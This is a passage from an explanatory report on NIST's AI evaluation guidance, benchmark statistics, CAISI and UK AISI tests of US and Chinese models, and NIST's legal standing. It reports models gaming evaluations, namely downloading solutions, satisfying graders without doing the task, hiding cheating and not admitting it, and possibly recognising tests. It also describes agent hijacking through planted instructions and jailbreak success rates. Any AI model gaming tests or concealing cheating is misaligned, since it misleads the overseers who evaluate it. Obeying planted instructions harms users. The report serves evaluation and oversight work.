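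The centre used an AI tool to search its old test logs for cheating, and its staff checked the successful cases by hand. NIST described two kinds of cheating, one of which was solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer while taking the test. On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past hacking competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved tasks in three instances by downloading solutions posted online.

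The other kind was grader gaming, in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to make a server stop responding. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data. The server stopped responding, and the scoring program recorded a success because it checked nothing else.

Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the centre's benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the centre found that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the bug, which added one percentage point to its score. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Other evaluators have seen bigger effects. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosted many of the benchmarks in its tests, the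 models' performance dropped by about 15%.

NIST says the centre responded by running coding evaluations offline and letting models in cybersecurity evaluations install software and visit approved websites. It also rewrote its instructions to models. One test had forbidden them to look up any further information about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download and study the software's source code. Models may now consult the source code, but not published analyses of the flaw or ready-made attack programs.

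NIST also recommends reading the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did. There are usually too many for people to read, so the centre has several AI models review each one and combines their verdicts. The reviewing models did better when they were given the intended solution, and their disagreements helped staff find unclear rules.

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. According to CyberScoop, the institute can currently catch cheating with a mix of manual review and AI monitoring, but it warned that future models may be better at hiding it.

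### What a five-point lead is worth

Once the scores are clean, the evaluator has to work out how much of any difference between models is due to chance. Suppose models A and B each answer 200 questions once. A gets 140 right (70%) and B gets 150 right (75%).

A different set of 200 similar questions would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a score p on n unrelated questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 3.2 percentage points for A and 3.1 for B. If the two results are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, about 4.5 points.

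A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from roughly −4 to +14 points, so the data are compatible with B being much better, no better or slightly worse. An evaluator would need about 610 questions, three times as many, for a five-point lead like this to be statistically significant.

When both models answer the same questions, the evaluator can make a better comparison. Questions that are hard for both models or easy for both don't affect the comparison, so only the questions on which the models disagree matter.

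Suppose both models get the same 136 questions right and the same 46 wrong. A alone gets 4 right and B alone gets 14, so the totals are still 140 and 150. The models disagree on 18 questions, or 9%, and the standard error of the difference is √((0.09 − 0.05²)/200), about 2.1 points. The interval now runs from 0.9 to 9.1, which excludes zero, so B's lead is statistically significant.

The result depends on how often the models disagree. If A alone had answered 10 questions correctly and B alone 20, the totals would still have been 140 and 150, but the standard error would have been 2.7 points and the interval would just have included zero. A reader who sees only "70%" and "75%" cannot tell these two cases apart, which is a good reason to publish results for each question.

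**Related questions** have the opposite effect. Suppose the 200 questions cover 40 computer programs, with five questions on each. If B happens to be strong on one program, it may beat A on all five questions about it, and those five wins amount to one piece of evidence.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a group and ρ is how strongly B's advantage over A is correlated between questions in the same group. ρ is 0 if those questions are uncorrelated and 1 if they all give the same result. With m = 5 and a fairly modest ρ of 0.25, the multiplier is 2. The 200 questions then give only as much information as 100 uncorrelated ones, the standard error rises from 2.1 to 3.0 points, and B's lead is no longer significant.

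### A fixed set of questions and the wider class

A language model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Running each question several times averages out this inconsistency, but how much this helps depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

AI 800-3 distinguishes between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the exact questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is expected performance across the wider class of similar questions. Both estimates can be 70%, but they have different margins of error.

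Suppose model A always gets 100 of the 200 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 80. Its expected score is 70%. Luck on those 80 questions causes a run-to-run variance of 0.10, averaged over all 200 questions. The choice of questions adds a variance of 0.11, because some are easy for A and some are hard. The total is 0.21, which equals p(1 − p) when the expected score p is 0.7.

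With k runs of each question, the standard error is √(0.10/200k) for benchmark accuracy and √((0.11 + 0.10/k)/200) for generalised accuracy:

| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 4 | 1.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 20 | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 points |

Repeated runs can therefore establish A's score on these 200 questions as precisely as the evaluator likes, but the error for the wider class of questions never falls below 2.3 points because only 200 were sampled. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

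The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 3.2 percentage points for a single run. That is right for accuracy on the wider class of questions (generalised accuracy) but too large for accuracy on the fixed set. Evaluators often report one accuracy figure without specifying which they mean. Generalised accuracy is usually more useful, because most readers of a report on hacking ability care about hacking in general, not about 200 particular questions.

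AI 800-3 also recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. The simplest version assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and it estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. NIST tried the technique on results from 22 leading language models on three well-known benchmarks. It often produced narrower margins of error than simpler methods, but it depends on more assumptions, which evaluators need to check.

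The technique can also show where more testing would help. The models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one made up of word problems about tables of data and the other asking whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic set, the models' performance on the table set varied less when the same question was rerun but more from question to question. An evaluator with a limited budget would therefore gain relatively more from writing new questions for the table set and from rerunning existing questions in the logic set.

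### Reporting the result

A good report gives the score with its margin of error, the ability the evaluator set out to measure, and the settings. It also says whether safeguards were on and how the evaluator looked for cheating. These details can be hard to find. The centre had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and NIST discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted.

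NIST encourages evaluators to share transcripts, or at least those from a representative sample of tasks. A government tester often cannot share them, because the benchmark is private or the developer considers the material a commercial secret. In that case, NIST suggests publishing the settings and the method of review. This helps, but outsiders still cannot check whether the evaluator missed something.

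### From a score to a real-world risk

An evaluator can follow all of this advice and still measure the wrong thing. In the hacking example, a model that exploits 75% of known flaws may not help criminals much if their main difficulty is getting into a company's network unnoticed. A model that exploits only 20% could be dangerous if criminals can attack thousands of companies at once. Adding more test questions would shrink the margin of error, but it wouldn't help the evaluator determine which situation is closer to the truth.

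The network advises evaluators to use expert judgement and a threat model (an account of who might do what, and how) to support the link between a benchmark and a risk. It also warns that automated testing tends to favour abilities that a computer can easily score. DualChem has a version of this problem because it can show that a model answers difficult chemistry questions correctly, but not that a novice could carry out the procedure in a laboratory.

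Uplift studies, the subject of NIST's November draft, address this more directly because they measure what people can do with a model's help. They are slower and more expensive than benchmarks. Researchers also cannot ethically have volunteers make a real weapon, so they use safer tasks and then have to argue that the results apply to real weapons.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a more general, four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. Corporate Compliance Insights noted that the draft also includes a warning about Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

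### When a model may recognise the test

An evaluator also needs to know whether a model behaves the same way outside the test. Evaluations often contain clues that they are tests, such as unusually tidy instructions or a server that exists only to be attacked, and the network warns that a model's behaviour may change when it notices them. When a model's written reasoning mentions that it is probably being tested, the network tells evaluators to report this and discuss how it might affect the result.

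A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the network describes measuring such unspoken awareness as an open research problem. UK AISI similarly found that when models cheated, they often did not mention it in their reasoning. More realistic tests should help by removing clues, but an evaluator cannot be sure that none remain.

A model's ability to recognise a test affects some results more than others. If a model writes a working attack program without cheating, it can write one, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have held back or the evaluator might have used poor prompts. Tests of what a model tends to do are affected most. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests in an evaluation might refuse far fewer in ordinary use, and NIST's guidance does not yet offer a way to estimate the difference.

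## What has the centre tested, and what did it find?

The centre says that by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with AI developers, some of them on models not yet released. It has published detailed results for only a handful of models, most of them Chinese. Its recent reports include the latest American models mainly for comparison.

### How the centre gets access to models

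The centre needs the developer's cooperation to test an American model before release. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called AISI. It planned to work with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, said that UK AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024.

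On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that the centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. Staff from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the centre convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which is useful when a good test question would itself reveal secrets about weapons or hacking.

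Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. NIST's online list of the centre's news on 4 June is consistent with this, since it included a report from 1 May but apparently not the 5 May announcement. But two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models.

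The centre needs no agreement to test most of the Chinese models in its reports because they are "open-weight", meaning that their developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model. The centre usually runs these models on its own cloud servers rather than through the developers' online services. It warns that tests through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

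### The joint tests with Britain in 2024

AISI and UK AISI published two joint pre-deployment evaluations in late 2024. The first covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and the second covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The institutes had access to each model for a limited time and gave their findings to the developer before release.

The US and UK institutes divided the work, and each ran its own tests. Some were question-and-answer tests, and others had the model work as an agent. Scientists also watched the models at work. The main scores come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The best score by any comparison model is in brackets.

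| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK AISI: "apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| AISI: improving a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Neither model was a dramatic advance on its rivals. On US AISI's 40 cybersecurity challenges, Sonnet solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems no other model had solved. But it did worse than the best comparison model on UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks, so either institute's results alone would have given the wrong impression.

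The o1 scores may also be too low. The version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They said a version better adapted to tools might score higher.

Comparing scores between the two reports is risky, even on tests with the same description. In November, none of the four models in the comparison scored above 36% on UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks. In December, when the same four were compared with o1, the best of them scored 46%. Upgraded Sonnet's score on AISI's machine-learning tasks fell from 57% to at most 49%. The institutes had probably changed the agents' set-up, the tasks or both.

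AISI found that Sonnet did about as well as the comparison models on multiple-choice biology research questions, and in most cases much worse than human experts. When AISI gave it specialist software for analysing biological data, its results improved and sometimes exceeded the experts'. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

The institutes also tested Sonnet with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Publicly available jailbreaks worked in most of AISI's tests. The institutes noted that developers have other protections against misuse, so this result was not enough to determine how risky the released product would be.

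### The 2025 DeepSeek report and its critics

The centre's first big report on Chinese models appeared on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to study frontier models from China and publish the results. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gave these main results:

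- The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- R1-0528, which the centre considered DeepSeek's most secure model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The figure for the American models was 8%.
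- Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The "12 times" figure concerns agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email. The centre had earlier extended AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for measuring this. In one of the added tasks, described by NIST, the planted text tells the agent to email a link to everyone the user is due to meet. The link supposedly leads to meeting notes but could belong to the attacker. The DeepSeek report also used AgentDojo, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. In simulation, hijacked agents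 sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

**The choice of models** drew some criticism. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the centre had not tested DeepSeek's newer V3.2, but DeepSeek released that model the same week as the report, so the omission was hard to avoid. The absence of some American models matters more. *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (Hansen, 2025) noted that the comparison left out xAI's Grok, which had generated misinformation and hateful language. The report's statements about "U.S. models" are based on four models from two companies.

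The cost comparison was narrower still. The centre paired DeepSeek's V3.1 with a smaller American model to match their performance, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that this model, GPT-5 mini, was the cheaper of the two. The centre explained its choice and acknowledged the comparison's limits, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's list prices were lower, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explained that retries and calls to other software raised the total bill. The comparison is sensible for a company looking for the cheapest model that can do a job, but one pair of models doesn't support NIST's broader heading that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models".

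**The measure of political content** is harder to defend as a test of bias. The centre wrote its own test because no standard one existed. TechRepublic reported that, on one set of questions, V3.1's answers matched misleading party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. This difference is worth knowing about, especially for anyone building a Chinese-language product, but describing it as "four times" makes it sound more alarming than giving the rates of 5% and 2–3%.

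In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Eric Hartford objected that the centre had not tested American models for American bias. The centre said it ran the test because it had been tasked with assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI, which explains why it looked for Chinese narratives. But a buyer who wants a politically neutral model would also need to know how American models handle subjects on which the US government has an official position.

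Hartford also complained that outsiders could not reproduce the results from the centre's private benchmarks. He is right, although keeping a benchmark private also guards against models that have memorised the answers. But most of the capability tests that Tom's Hardware named were public, as are the DeepSeek weights, so other researchers could check much of the report.

His strongest point is about how the government presented the results. In NIST's press release, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The phrase "adversary AI" also appeared in news coverage, including the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. A hijacking test can show that a DeepSeek agent is a poor choice for handling a company's email, but not that all use of foreign AI is dangerous. For instance, a university that runs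 V3.1 on an isolated computer to sort old newspaper articles faces little risk from planted instructions. Hartford concluded that the report was "industrial policy, not neutral evaluation". It was arguably both, since a president had asked for it for reasons of national competition, but the jailbreak and hijacking results would still matter to a buyer with no interest in that competition.

Supporters of tougher policy towards China have also relied on the reports. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted five reports since January 2025 and wrote that they had found "deep ideological alignment" with the Communist Party (CNAS, 2026), though the 5% and 12% figures hardly justify the word "deep".

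The centre's next report, in December 2025, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of party talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. The centre had added questions since the DeepSeek report and warned readers not to compare the two sets of political scores. The three reports that followed in 2026 concentrated on capabilities, cost and security, and had no results on political content.

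Kimi's technical results were mixed. It solved 40% of the Cybench hacking tasks, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. It also trailed GPT-5 at fixing software bugs, scoring 56.2% against 63%. But it scored 93.1% on a set of problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, beating every American model in the comparison.

### Where "about 8 months" comes from

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) tested it that month and concluded that its capabilities lagged behind the frontier "by about 8 months".

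The centre tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas. The table compares the model's scores with those of two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Area | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
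| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| **Combined score** | | **800** | **999** | **1260** |

The centre calculated the combined score using a simple version of item response theory, the same ability-minus-difficulty approach that NIST tried in AI 800-3. It fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones.

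The centre then puts ability on a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

The centre plotted each country's best models by score and release date. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

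The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way. American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so 28 points is about a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks can matter much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

The weights help to explain this. The five areas count equally, as do the benchmarks within each area. Of the nine benchmarks, only CTF-Archive-Diamond tests cybersecurity and only ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, so each gets a fifth of the weight. PortBench gets a tenth. V4 Pro is furthest behind on these three benchmarks, which together make up half of the weight. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but the scores there are so close to 100% that they barely separate the leading models.

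CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. V4 Pro attempted only some of them, and the centre used item response theory to estimate its score on the whole set, so the 32% is partly a prediction. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, using hidden tests to check the new version. The centre built it and keeps it private. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of abstract reasoning problems. The version used here isn't public either, though some outside organisations may have seen it.

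The centre said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them for their results. That rules out the crudest cherry-picking, but the centre already knew from the earlier reports that Chinese models were relatively weak at software engineering and hacking, so the selection wasn't necessarily neutral. The private tests have the advantage that V4 Pro could not have learned their answers in training. Its weaker results on them might mean that DeepSeek's own figures overstated its ability, or that the private tests measure skills DeepSeek had worked on less, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

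A buyer who wants help with mathematics can largely ignore the eight-month figure. The PortBench score is more useful than the average for someone who wants an agent to do long programming jobs.

The same report was more favourable to DeepSeek on cost. The centre compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar performance and prices. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks the centre could compare, ranging from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. The centre included this result in its key findings, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted to promote American products.

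### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model released by the Beijing company Z.ai in June 2026. The centre judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point. Its overall capabilities were close to those of GPT-5.2, then about six months old, and its hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, then about four months old. The centre had dropped abstract reasoning from the overall score, so the six-month figure is not directly comparable with the eight-month figure for V4 Pro.

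The report covers security in more depth than the one on V4 Pro. Its cybersecurity tests included ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5, and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

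GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking. The centre tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. DeepSeek's models had done far worse the previous year, so Chinese models are not all easy to hijack.

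When the centre tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even under a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

The comparison partly reflects how the companies deliver their products. The centre tested the American models with the filters their developers run around them, but tested GLM-5.2 without filters because people who download it get none. The centre also noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals entirely, so these tests understate how easily people can misuse it.

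The centre tried to test GLM-5.2's capabilities fairly. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for mathematics, a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It also reproduced two of the company's own results to check that it was running the model correctly. It ran the American models in these tests with their filters turned off.

NIST published the report on 17 July. Six days later the centre and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. Transformer had reported that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments in June, but given these two publications, any halt still in force in July was incomplete.

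The two institutes tested only Kimi K3's hacking ability and described their results as preliminary. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. GLM-5.2's own report had given that model 21.4% on the same benchmark, so small gaps between reports deserve little weight. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

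The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. They estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for all 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result suggests a threat to small, badly protected companies more than to a bank with a security team. Even one success in ten is worrying for an open-weight model, because an attacker with enough computing power can keep trying and no company can withdraw access.

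### How the centre compares with UK AISI

Published figures for the funding gap between the two institutes look inconsistent. The Associated Press, in a story on ABC News, put UK AISI's budget at about eight times the centre's $10 million a year, but Transformer wrote that it was almost six times the centre's funding.

The one-eighth and one-sixth estimates differ mainly because Transformer included a loan. It counted $10 million from Congress plus half of a $10 million loan that the centre was to receive over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. That makes about $15 million for 2026. Both estimates imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. One-eighth better describes the centre's regular funding, while about one-sixth better describes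 what it could spend in 2026.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. If both ratios are right, it has more money per employee too. Some of the work is expensive. For example, each attempt at the simulated network attack could use up to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

The gap seems to show in system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a model and what they found. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the centre. It concluded that the British had been better at this work, but noted that the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

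The cards are weak evidence of how much testing the centre does. In late 2024 it tested o1 with UK AISI, and OpenAI's system card mentioned both institutions' tests but left out the results. The centre may also find things that it can discuss only in classified settings. Still, if it had found many serious flaws that it could share, at least a few would probably appear in the cards beside the British ones. A fairer comparison would count the flaws each institute reported to developers, and how many the developers fixed before release.

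## What legal force do NIST's guidance and tests have today?

NIST's guidance and tests have no legal force by themselves. A company that ignores the AI RMF breaks no federal law, and a developer can release a model that did badly in the centre's tests. But a state legislature, a customer or a court can give NIST's documents legal effect, and other federal agencies have powers over AI companies that NIST lacks.

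### State laws that refer to NIST

For two years, the usual example of a law giving NIST's guidance legal force was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The Act did not require companies to follow the AI RMF. But a company accused of breaking the law would have had a defence if it had found and fixed the violation itself and otherwise followed the latest AI RMF, ISO 42001 or a comparable framework.

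The defence never applied to anyone. The act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which does not mention NIST. The new law will require companies to tell people when software materially influences a decision about matters such as their job, loan or home. Companies must also explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer a human review where that is "commercially reasonable".

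The legislature also dropped the duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to maintain a risk-management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). Losing the NIST defence therefore matters less to companies, because the main duties it covered are gone too. The new law covers decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Guides written before May 2026 may still describe the old defence as current law.

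Texas law still refers to NIST. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to do certain things, such as incite suicide or unlawfully discriminate against a protected group. The state attorney general can seek between $80,000 and $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured.

A defendant escapes liability if it "discovers a violation" in one of several ways, including feedback from others and its own testing. Discovery through "an internal review process" also counts, but only if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework.

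Lawyers can read this sentence in two ways. The law firm Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* treats compliance with the profile as a defence by itself. On a literal reading, the company must also have discovered the violation through its own review. Suppose a software company follows the profile but learns only from the attorney general's letter that an engineer deliberately set its hiring tool to reject older applicants. The company has a defence only on the law firm's reading. The literal reading is more convincing because the broader one makes the words "an internal review process" redundant.

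Either way, the defence gives companies that follow NIST's guidance only a modest advantage. Every company gets 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general can sue, and the law presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it used NIST's guidance.

Because the Texas defence refers to the "most recent version" of the profile, NIST can change what the defence requires by editing the profile, without any vote in Texas. If the White House's instruction to revise the AI RMF eventually leads NIST to cut the profile's material on misinformation, a Texas company could drop its work on misinformation and keep its defence.

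California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, applies mainly to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name the AI RMF or require developers to adopt it. A developer could presumably explain that it considered NIST's guidance and preferred its own methods.

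But SB 53 also requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer writes "we follow AI 800-2 when we run benchmarks" in its framework, that promise is enforceable, even though AI 800-2 is a voluntary NIST draft. This gives companies a reason to describe NIST's guidance in vague terms, or to promise only what they already do.

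SB 53 also lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal "guidance document" in place of the state's own rules on reporting serious incidents, if the federal standards are at least roughly as strict. The ten practices on AI incidents that the centre and two other agencies published on 16 October 2026 probably wouldn't qualify. Under the practices, developers should meet any legal reporting duties they already have, but only "voluntarily share" further details with the centre and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

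### Contracts and government purchasing

A contract can bind the people who sign it to follow almost any document. The hospital in the triage example could require its chatbot vendor to follow the AI RMF and sue for breach of contract if the vendor did not.

Such a clause may be less useful than it looks, because the AI RMF sets no pass mark and a vendor with weak testing can plausibly claim to have followed it. The hospital would do better to specify required results, such as a maximum error rate for each patient group, and use NIST's text as a checklist when drafting them.

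The federal government has already made some of NIST's cybersecurity guidance compulsory for its suppliers. A standard clause in defence contracts requires companies that handle certain sensitive information to follow SP 800-171, a NIST publication on protecting it. A contractor that falsely claims to comply can be sued under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, but NIST has no part in the enforcement.

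An agency could use the same method for AI by writing the AI RMF or an evaluation manual into its purchase contracts. NIST's control overlays for AI may become binding sooner, because federal agencies already have to choose safeguards for their own systems from the catalogue the overlays are based on.

### NIST guidance in a negligence case

A person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts often consider industry practice and the recommendations of respected bodies, so NIST's guidance can serve as evidence of what reasonable care requires, even though it is voluntary.

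Such evidence is rarely decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the appeals court still held these tugs' owners liable, because an entire industry can be careless. An AI company that follows the AI RMF might likewise be held liable if a cheap and obvious precaution would have prevented the harm.

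The paperwork can also help a patient who sues the hospital. Suppose a patient who needed an interpreter has a heart attack after the chatbot sent her to the waiting room. If the hospital had acted on the 9% error rate its test found for such patients, its file would show care. If it had recorded the error rate and gone ahead anyway, the file would be the patient's best evidence. A hospital that never ran the test would have no such record, but it would have to explain why it hadn't followed widely known federal advice.

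The October practices could matter more in court than the AI RMF because they are much more specific. They recommend that developers restrict an agent's network access to a strict list of approved destinations, and start or resume training only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. If an agent escaped from a test and damaged another company's systems, that company's lawyers could ask whether the developer had kept such a list. The developer could correctly answer that the practices were voluntary, but a jury might give that little weight.

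### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The centre's tests have less legal force than the guidance because no state law or standard contract clause refers to them. The main federal document on testing before release, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the leading role to other agencies.

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May but withdrew it, saying he worried about the American lead over China, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days,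 according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

| Task under the order | Who is in charge | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
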